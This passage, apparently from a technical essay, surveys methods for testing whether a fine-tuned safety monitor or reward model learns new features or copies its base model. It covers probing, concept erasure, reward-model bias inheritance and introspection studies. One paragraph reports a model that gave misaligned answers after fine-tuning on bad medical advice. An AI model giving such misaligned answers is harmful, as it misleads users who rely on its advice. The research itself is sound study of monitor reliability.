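| Learned | A noisy version | 0.385 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Learned | Nothing | 0.385 | 0 | 0.385 |
| Noisy copy | All of it | 0 | 0.385 | 0 |

The noisy version correlates with $v$ at 0.6. In the table, C and F are also assumed to contain a little random noise, because without it some residuals would be exactly zero and their correlations would be undefined.

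In the first row, C is not a copy of P's score, but it needs no new features, so the developer could have had the same monitor by training a few hundred weights. In the second row, fine-tuning improved a rough feature that P already had, and the 95% interval of 0.26 to 0.37 is well above zero. In the third row, C has a feature that a linear head can't find in P's last layer. In the last row, P's layer held useful information, but fine-tuning failed to use it and added only noise.

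A badly trained frozen head can make features that P already had look new. Suppose P's last layer contains all of $v$, but the developer trained the head on too few messages, so what F adds to P correlates with $v$ at only 0.9. Then r(C,Y | P,F) is 0.18, which is highly significant with 1,000 messages, although C uses nothing that P lacked. The developer should also repeat the test on P's earlier layers, because they may contain information that the last layer discarded.

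A more powerful head has the opposite problem. If it has many layers of its own, it can learn to detect danger from almost any description of the message, and everything C does will look like reuse. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) explains why the type of head has to be part of the definition. In ordinary information theory, an encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the plain text does, but a simple model can extract more of it from the plain text. Everything C computes was already implicit in the message, so a "new" feature of C is one that fine-tuning has made accessible to a given type of head, such as a linear one.

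Hewitt and colleagues compare whole representations instead of scores. They train one probe on a baseline representation and another on the baseline together with the representation under study, then subtract the first probe's performance from the second's. For the monitor, P's activations would be the baseline and C's the representation under study. Comparing a probe on C alone with a probe on P could miss what C has gained if fine-tuning also destroyed something useful. In the language model ELMo, that kind of comparison made the second of two layers seem to add less information about words' parts of speech than the first (0.16 bits against 0.20). The gap narrowed (0.20 against 0.22) when they counted only information that the input layer lacked.

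### Wrappers around old abilities

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) used tasks so simple that they knew what each model could do before fine-tuning. They compiled some of their models from a program and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. In the main experiment, a model that could count the letter *a* in a string was fine-tuned to count the letter *b*. In some versions, every training string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could succeed by counting *a* and adding one, which is a pure copy (C = P + 1) in the terms used for the monitor.

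When only 0.1% of the counting examples in pretraining were about *b*, the fine-tuned model generally did well only on strings that followed this pattern. When the share was 10% or 30%, it learned to count *b* in other strings too, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings broke the pattern.

Jain and colleagues call the change behind the first result a wrapper, meaning a small, localised transformation on top of an old ability. At the lower of two learning rates, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons brought back the ability to count *a* and made the model worse at counting *b*. In most cases, linear probes could still read the number of *a*'s from the model's intermediate layers.

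They then trained the models to count *a* again, which they call reverse fine-tuning. Models that had practised *b* more often in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and the others took about 3,000. A comparison model pretrained to count *b* needed 4,500 steps and the higher learning rate to learn to count *a*.

The result also held for small models that write children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then reversed the training. With one method, the share of stories with a twist rose from 12% to 56% in 30 steps. In a control model pretrained on stories without twists, it rose from 12% to 31%. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from very few stories.

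This is strong evidence that old abilities survive fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that new ones are absent. The models that learned to count *b* properly could still count *a*. Likewise, if C quickly relearns to score toxicity, its toxicity features have survived, but it may also have learned features for danger. Whether a model learned only a wrapper also depended on how it was trained. In the compiled models, attention shifted away from *a* only when the learning rate was high and the shortcut was missing from the data. A monitor trained with a low learning rate on messages where toxicity and danger mostly coincide is therefore at particular risk of learning only a wrapper.

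A fine-tuned model can retain an ability that no longer shows in its outputs. Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, fine-tuned image classifiers on only some of the classes they had been trained to recognise. On one set of sketches, accuracy on the left-out classes fell from about 23% to 3%, yet the features for telling these classes apart had usually improved. Accuracy fell because the network had come to give the other classes much higher scores, and adding a constant to the left-out classes' scores restored most of the lost accuracy. The features did get worse with some optimisers and badly chosen settings.

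### Abilities that depend on the new weights

According to *Training Prompt Matters* (2026), recent studies show that fine-tuning mainly changes which existing abilities an input activates. Newer experiments suggest that this is true of only some tasks. As a language model reads, it stores numbers for each token in a KV cache, which it uses when it writes its answer. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) gave an original model the cache of its fine-tuned version, and vice versa, for 12 tasks and three models.

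Habits such as always answering in German mostly transferred with the cache. The original model adopted them when it used the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model lost them when it used the original's. The same was largely true of harmful tendencies. After training on bad medical advice, one model gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model gave none by itself, but gave them 4.8% of the time with the fine-tuned model's cache.

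Skills such as extracting records from text or converting Hungarian spelling into sounds mostly remained in the changed weights. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning a habit, like steering, activates something the original model can already do. The skills needed the changed weights when the model was answering, but this doesn't prove that those weights contain new features, because they could be making better use of old ones. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the main experiments used LoRA at a single learning rate. With higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, the models seemed to depend less on the cache.

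### Splitting each layer's output in two

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measure how much fine-tuning contributes to a model's response to a single prompt. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running list of activations, $x_l$. Let $f_P$ and $f_C$ be what layer $l$ adds in the original and the fine-tuned model. Then C's next activations are

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \underbrace{f_P(x_l)}_{\text{PTC}_l} + \underbrace{f_C(x_l) - f_P(x_l)}_{\text{FTC}_l}.$$

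PTC is the pretraining component and FTC the fine-tuning component. The split is exact, and the developer can calculate it for any transformer whose original version is available. The tuning contribution, or TuCo, is the relative size of the second component, summed over all the layers at the last token:

$$\text{TuCo} = \frac{\lVert \sum_l \text{FTC}_l \rVert}{\lVert \sum_l \text{PTC}_l \rVert + \lVert \sum_l \text{FTC}_l \rVert}.$$

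Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ adds up the absolute values of a list. If the two sums have sizes of 30 and 10, TuCo is 0.25.

Nuti and colleagues also prove that a small fine-tuning component limits how far the models' final activations can differ. Let $\beta$ be the largest value that the same ratio, taken over all tokens, reaches at any depth. For a model with $L$ layers,

$$\lVert x_L^C - x_L^P \rVert \le L\,M\,(1+K)^L\,\frac{\beta}{1-\beta},$$

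where $M$ is the largest output an original layer can produce and $K$ is how fast that output can change with its input. The bound is zero when β is zero, but otherwise it is very loose. With 32 layers and $K = 1$, the factor $(1+K)^L$ exceeds four billion. It also works in only one direction, because a later layer can cancel what an earlier one added.

To check that the component affects behaviour, Nuti and colleagues multiplied it by a factor α between 0.75 and 1.25. Choosing the best α for each of 57 multiple-choice subjects significantly improved accuracy on 71% of them, with average gains of 1 to 2.7% on questions not used to choose α. The best α could be below 1, so these gains don't mean that more fine-tuning would have helped. On questions about beliefs, raising α to 1.25 made one Llama 2 model agree with Christian statements 24% more often.

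TuCo measures the size of the change, so it can't show whether C has learned the new task. The noisy copy could have a large fine-tuning component made up entirely of noise. Lowering α from 1 to 0 and recalculating r(C,Y | P) at each step would be a more useful test. At α = 0, C's head receives activations from P's original layers, so any partial correlation that remains must come from features P already had. A drop is harder to interpret, because C's head was trained on the changed activations and may not work properly with the original ones.

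### Fine-tuning compared with training from scratch

A network trained from scratch on the new task shows what a solution looks like without pretraining, so it can serve as a reference model R. *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task* (Lin, 2024) compares a fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, with one trained from scratch. Each prompt described how strongly the motion and the colour of some dots each favoured left or right. A cue at the start indicated whether to use motion or colour.

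The network trained from scratch needed ten times as many examples to reach the same accuracy. Lin then switched off each of the 144 attention heads, the small units that move information between tokens, one at a time. In the fine-tuned network, the heads that mattered most were mainly in later layers. In the network trained from scratch, only switching off heads in the first layer caused a drastic loss. Those heads attended to the numbers in the prompt.

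Lin concludes that the fine-tuned network relies on general language abilities from pretraining. This is plausible because the important heads showed no attention pattern specific to the task. But those heads may only produce the wording of the answer, while other parts of the network determine what the answer is. As Lin acknowledges, the study covers a single task and much of the evidence is qualitative.

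Lin also used probes to predict each network's answer from the output of single heads. In the network trained from scratch, the probes were less accurate on first-layer heads than on later ones, even though the first layer was the one the network couldn't work without. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which parts of a network matter.

### Removing what the classifier reads

A removal test checks whether C depends on a feature by erasing it and measuring C's performance again. If P's output layer computes its score as $w \cdot h$, the developer could start to erase toxicity by deleting the part of the activations $h$ that lies along $w$. But the remaining activations may still correlate with toxicity, and a linear head could use them.

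*LEACE* (2023) describes a method that removes everything a linear probe could use to predict a concept, while changing the activations as little as possible. If the concept is P's score, the method amounts to subtracting from each activation what a straight line through P's scores predicts:

$$h' = h - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h,P)}{\mathrm{Var}(P)}\,(P - \bar P).$$

If C is a linear head on P's frozen layer, its output after the erasure is the residual $e_C$, apart from a constant. In the running example, the erasure lowers the output's correlation with the ratings from 0.60 to 0.20/0.60, or 0.33, for the monitor that learned, and from 0.40 to zero for the noisy copy. Dividing 0.33 by $\sqrt{0.75}$, the standard deviation of the ratings' residual, gives the same partial correlation as before, 0.385. For such a head, the removal test therefore provides no information beyond the partial correlation.

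The test is more informative for a fully fine-tuned C, because the developer can erase toxicity from an early layer and run the later layers on what remains, which shows how much they depend on toxicity. Even a good monitor will probably lose some accuracy, since toxicity helps to predict danger. The developer should therefore run the same test on the reference models and check whether C loses more accuracy than they do.

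The erasure also has to be complete, removing all toxicity information, and selective, leaving other features intact. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) recommends checking both with separate validation probes. After the erasure, a probe for toxicity should do no better than guessing, and probes for unrelated properties should give the same outputs as before. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets a similar standard for behaviour, requiring that the ability that depends on the erased concept get worse while everything else stays the same.

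An older method of erasing a concept deletes one direction after another until a probe can no longer find the concept. But *LEACE* reports that after 20 rounds on the language model BERT, a probe could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. By then the method had removed hundreds of dimensions, so any damage to the model might have had nothing to do with parts of speech. Deleting the same number of random directions would give a fairer baseline.

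Linear erasure, like regressing a confounder out of a model's inputs, leaves nonlinear relationships in place, so C could still depend on toxicity even if erasing it doesn't change C's performance. Erasure also requires a concept that can be meaningfully absent. *LIBERTy* (2026) applies the method to disease symptoms, which a patient may not have, but not to gender or occupation. Toxicity meets this requirement, but the type of danger in a message would not.

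Despite these problems, a removal test can show whether a network uses a feature, which a probe can't. A network may encode a feature that it hardly uses, as the balanced network did with sex in Achara and colleagues' study of hair colour. In BERT, parts of speech are easiest to read from the earlier layers, but erasing them has most of its effect in layer 11, near the end of the network.

### When theory predicts new features

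Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, show that the scale of a network's weights influences whether fine-tuning reuses old features. They study a simplified network in which each input feature $d$ has a single overall weight, $\beta_d$. Many combinations of weights fit the fine-tuning data perfectly, and training picks the one with the lowest penalty. When the weights start small and the first layer's are much larger than the second's, this penalty is

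$$\sum_d \frac{(\beta_d^{\text{new}})^2}{|\beta_d^{\text{old}}|}.$$

Using a feature with an old weight of 0.01 then adds 100 times as much to the penalty as using one with an old weight of 1, so the network will fit the new labels with its old features where it can. With the opposite balance between the layers, the penalty approaches $\sum_d |\beta_d^{\text{new}}|$, which pushes the network towards using few features, whether old or new. Anguita and colleagues prove that no setting produces both effects at full strength, though intermediate settings produce some of each.

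An experiment tested the idea on image networks that had learned 98 classes and then had to tell apart two more. Starting pretraining with smaller weights in the earlier layers improved accuracy on the new classes. This fits the theory, but the experiment did not control how much the features of the old and new classes overlapped.

Boursier and Flammarion compared several ways to fine-tune the two-layer networks described earlier, in an experiment with 20 old features, one new feature and 4,000 examples. Training a linear head on frozen features could not reduce the error below a certain level. Full fine-tuning fitted the training data almost perfectly, but it distorted the old features and did badly on new data. Training the head first and the whole network afterwards only delayed the distortion. Letting the output layer learn much faster than the hidden layer, as their proof requires, almost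 entirely prevented the distortion.

The developer can measure distortion in C as Boursier and Flammarion did, by freezing C's hidden layers and training a new head on the old task, here toxicity. If the new head is much worse than P at scoring toxicity, fine-tuning has damaged P's features. If it does as well as P, those features have survived, but C may also have learned new ones. The developer still needs the frozen-feature baseline to look for those.

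## Evidence from reward models and self-reporting language models

The toxicity monitor is hypothetical, but developers face the same question with real reward models. They make these by retraining a language model to score answers by how much people would prefer them. A chatbot trained on those scores may pick up the original language model's leanings as well as people's preferences.

Here C is the reward model, P is the language model it started from, and Y is people's choices between answers. P gives every possible answer a probability, which can serve as P's score for that answer even though P isn't a classifier.

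### What reward models keep from their starting model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading open reward models. Four were built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on versions of Meta's Llama 3. Each model scored one-word answers to 54 questions, half about the best or greatest thing and half about the worst.

The answers came from word lists that psychologists use to measure values in text. The lists cover agency words about individual goals, such as "success" and "capability", and communion words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". For each model and question, Christian and colleagues took the median rank of the words in each category.

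When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. A model that simply gave certain words high scores whatever the question would not show this reversal. The differences were of medium size, about 0.4 standard deviations. Among their ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models also had more communion words than agency words in their top ten, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3.

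The two groups also differed on a second set of lists, which covered five moral values. But the same group ranked words about authority, loyalty and sanctity higher whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst, so those differences may have little to do with values.

The ten models also differ in size and training. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, and none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. So this comparison alone can't show that the starting model caused the difference.

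### The difference before preference training

If the reward models inherited the difference, the language models they started from should show it too. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that small Gemma and Llama models assigned to 82 of the words. It appeared in both the chat versions and the versions that had only been pretrained.

They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. In theory, training a language model $\pi_1$ on a reward $r$, with a penalty for moving too far from $\pi_1$, produces a new model

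$$\pi_2(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_1(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ is an answer, $\beta$ sets how much the reward counts, and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a question, so it doesn't affect how the answers rank. Anyone can therefore take two language models and calculate the "implicit reward" that would turn one into the other, even if neither was trained from the other.

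The raw formula gives too much weight to words that neither model is likely to use. If one model gives a word a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a hundred million, the logarithm of the ratio is 9.2, compared with only 1.8 for a word whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.6. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces the first value to almost zero and the second to 0.63. To check the measure, they fine-tuned a Gemma model to answer with ten words about authority, and the measure ranked all ten highest.

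For the change from Gemma to Llama, the word with the highest implicit reward was "Freedom". "Love" came second to last, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with model size. So the difference exists before any preference training. But an implicit reward only compares two language models, and can't show how much of the difference remains after developers turn them into reward models.

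### Retraining with the same preference data

To find that out, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a Gemma model and a Llama model, with identical settings and data. Each training example was a pair of answers, one of which people had preferred. The loss for a pair was

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\right),$$

which falls as the model scores the preferred answer further above the other one.

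With 77,000 pairs from one dataset, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start. It narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing and never closed. With 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, the source of the data made little difference, but more data reduced the gap. Overcoming it seemed to take about 100,000 pairs.

That figure may not apply to other models. A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and training on 100,000 pairs did not close its gap with either of the others. Another group's Gemma- and Llama-based models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. But that group used a method designed to preserve the language model's ability to write, which may also have preserved its leanings.

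Because only the starting model differed between these runs, they are good evidence of inheritance. They don't show that the reward models learned nothing, because comparing two models with the same training data cancels out whatever both learned from it. Suppose the Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models are

$$C_G = 0.6\,P_G + 0.8\,L, \qquad C_L = 0.6\,P_L + 0.8\,L,$$

where $P_G$ and $P_L$ are the leanings of the two starting models and $L$ is what both learned from people's preferences. If all three are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1, $L$ accounts for 64% of the variance in each reward model's scores. But the difference between the reward models is $0.6(P_G - P_L)$, which doesn't contain $L$ at all.

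The training runs also show direct signs of learning. The Gemma-based model came to score agency words such as "choice" higher and communion words such as "volunteers" lower, while the Llama-based model raised "marriages" and lowered "accuracy". Preference data probably contain little about the greatest thing ever, so a reward model may rely on its starting model for that question and still have learned a great deal about ordinary answers. To test for copying, a developer would need pairs of answers that people have compared, and would check whether the difference in C's scores helps predict people's choices in a regression that also includes the difference in P's log-probabilities.

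### Reward scores with labels

ArmoRM, one of the ten reward models, combines 19 separate scores with labels such as "helpfulness", "safety" and "honesty", so in principle anyone can see why it rates one answer above another. A 2026 forum analysis tested whether each score measures the quality it is named after. Its figures need some caution because the analysis is unreviewed.

On 800 pairs of answers from a public preference dataset, only one of the 19 heads, readability, picked the preferred answer at least 65% of the time. The helpfulness head picked it 43% of the time, worse than guessing. On two other datasets, 17 and 18 of the heads reached 65%. The first dataset mixed pairs judged by people for helpfulness with pairs judged for harmlessness, and these criteria can favour opposite answers, so the low scores don't show that the heads had learned nothing.

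Pairs that differed mainly in one quality gave a clearer result, much as a conflict set does for the monitor. The verbosity head rose from 39% to 95% on pairs that differed mainly in verbosity. But on about 200 pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the safety head picked the more helpful answer 71% of the time and the helpfulness head only 67%. The four-point gap could be chance, but it suggests that the helpfulness head measures general quality as much as helpfulness. The helpfulness and correctness heads also had a rank correlation of 0.94, so they can hardly be measuring separate things.

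### Testing whether a model can predict itself

If the monitor is a language model, the developer could ask it whether it relies on toxicity. The answer is useful only if it depends on how this monitor works. A model could instead give a plausible answer based on general knowledge about monitors or patterns in its training data.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, designed a test that separates these possibilities, known as cross-prediction:

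1. Fine-tune a language model to predict properties of its own answers, such as the second character. This gives C.
2. Record C's actual answers, and fine-tune a different model R to predict the same properties of those answers.
3. Ask both models about new kinds of question, and compare their predictions with what C actually does, which is the target Y.

For example, C might have to predict the second character of the answer it would give if asked for the next animal in a list. It had to do this without first writing out the answer. Training used 30,000 examples from six datasets, and testing used six other datasets.

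| Model to predict | What to predict | Prediction by the model itself | Prediction by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Simple properties of its answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | Simple properties of its answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Whether its answer gives way to hints or pressure | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

R is a control because it learned from the same kind and number of examples of C's behaviour as C did. If C's predictions came only from patterns in those examples, R should predict C about as well as C does. R might still do worse because it is a weaker model, so Binder and colleagues ran the test in both directions. GPT-4o predicted Llama less accurately than Llama did, but being a weaker model can't explain this, because GPT-4o beat Llama at predicting GPT-4o. A shortage of examples doesn't explain it either, since GPT-4o's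 accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

A further experiment changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any new training in self-prediction. On questions where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

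Binder and colleagues suggest that C works out what it would answer and then derives the property from that answer. This would explain why the models failed with longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, because a model can't compose a whole review internally before writing its first word. The last row of the table also shows a failure, since GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour under pressure slightly better than Llama did. Self-prediction has little practical use for the monitor so far, because a developer who wants to know whether politeness would lower a message's score can rewrite the message and run the monitor again.

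### A nearly identical model as the control

GPT-4o and Llama differ in training data and design, so each may learn its own habits more easily than the other's. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore tests whether a model's answers match its own internal preferences better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

The study tested 21 open models without fine-tuning them. In the first experiment, each item was a pair of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. The model's own preference, P, was the difference between the log-probabilities it gave to the two sentences. To measure its stated preference, C, the study asked it questions such as which sentence is better English, and took the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible replies. The closest controls, R, were the word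 probabilities of models that differed only in their random seed.

The stated preferences were usually correct, but they followed the models' own probabilities only weakly. Across 294 pairs on which the models disagreed to some extent, the correlation between stated preferences and probabilities, r(C,P), never exceeded 0.25. A model's answers did not correlate significantly better with its own probabilities than with those of a seed variant or another model from the same family. The correlation with unrelated models' probabilities was lower by about 0.03. After Song and colleagues adjusted for the similarity between models' probabilities, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities was lower than expected. A second experiment, in which models judged which of two words better continues a text, gave similar results.

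A nearly identical model is a strict control because it shares almost everything with the original except its exact weights. But this similarity also makes an advantage hard to detect. Suppose C consists of the model's own preferences, P, plus unrelated noise, so that r(C,P) is 0.20, and a seed variant R correlates with P at 0.95. R then correlates with C at 0.19, although C draws only on P. The partial correlation r(C,P | R) is 0.06, which a test with 294 items would detect only about one time in five. Song and colleagues had more power because they combined many pairs of models, but they could still have missed a link this weak.

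Their comparison with less similar models is more informative. If C drew only on P, its correlation with other models should fall in proportion to their similarity to P. Its correlation with unrelated models was higher than their similarity predicted, which suggests that the answers rely heavily on knowledge of English that most models share. This might be expected, since the questions asked which sentence was better English, not which one the model was more likely to write.

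### Why the two studies disagree

Song and colleagues suggest that Binder and colleagues found an advantage because they trained the models to predict themselves and did not control for similarity between models. Binder and colleagues also asked what the model would do, while Song and colleagues asked about language and checked whether the answers reflected the model's probabilities. Both results could therefore be right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed.

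Part of the dispute concerns what counts as introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned concepts, but does not regard it as evidence that models are aware of their own processing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes a similar distinction. A model that predicts its answer by running the computation that would produce it uses information other models lack, but it need not represent anything about its own states.

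Singh and colleagues also show that a self-report can succeed without any access to the model's states. In an earlier study, language models had learned from examples to predict how strongly their stored knowledge would compete with a false claim in the prompt. The labels came from the models' internal activations, so success looked like introspection. Singh and colleagues trained simple probes only on the initial word representations of the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome". With three possible labels, Llama's accuracy on one version of the task was 46%, compared with 50% for the probe. Gemma's was 48%, compared with 57% for the probe.

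Another complication is that self-prediction training changes the behaviour the model has to predict. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) repeated this kind of training on four newer models and found large gains on new kinds of behaviour, from 45.8% to 73.6% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 34.2% to 70.2% for Qwen3 30B. But on a separate test of self-reports, Llama improved after the same training only because its behaviour became easier to predict. A rise in accuracy therefore isn't enough to show self-knowledge, and R has to predict the behaviour that C has after training.

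### Questions on which the models differ

Several studies have used cross-prediction to forecast whether a model will answer a question correctly. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested five model families and found that models had no consistent advantage in predicting their own success.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that agreement between models can hide any advantage a model's own activations have for predicting whether it will answer correctly. They trained probes on the activations of three models to predict whether one of them, the target model, would answer correctly. On complete test sets, probes on another model's activations usually did about as well as probes on the target's own. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so signs that one model would succeed also predicted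 success for the other.

Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes on the target model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5%, which was statistically significant for all three models and all three factual datasets. There was still no advantage in mathematics. The researchers suggest that factual recall depends on what each model has memorised.

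The 5% probably overstates how much the target model's activations add. On these questions, the target model fails whenever the other model succeeds, so a probe that learned on the full dataset to treat signs of the other model's success as signs of the target's success makes worse predictions here. But this can only happen if the other model's activations contain information about that model's own success beyond how hard the question is, so the result is still evidence that models carry some information specific to their own factual knowledge.
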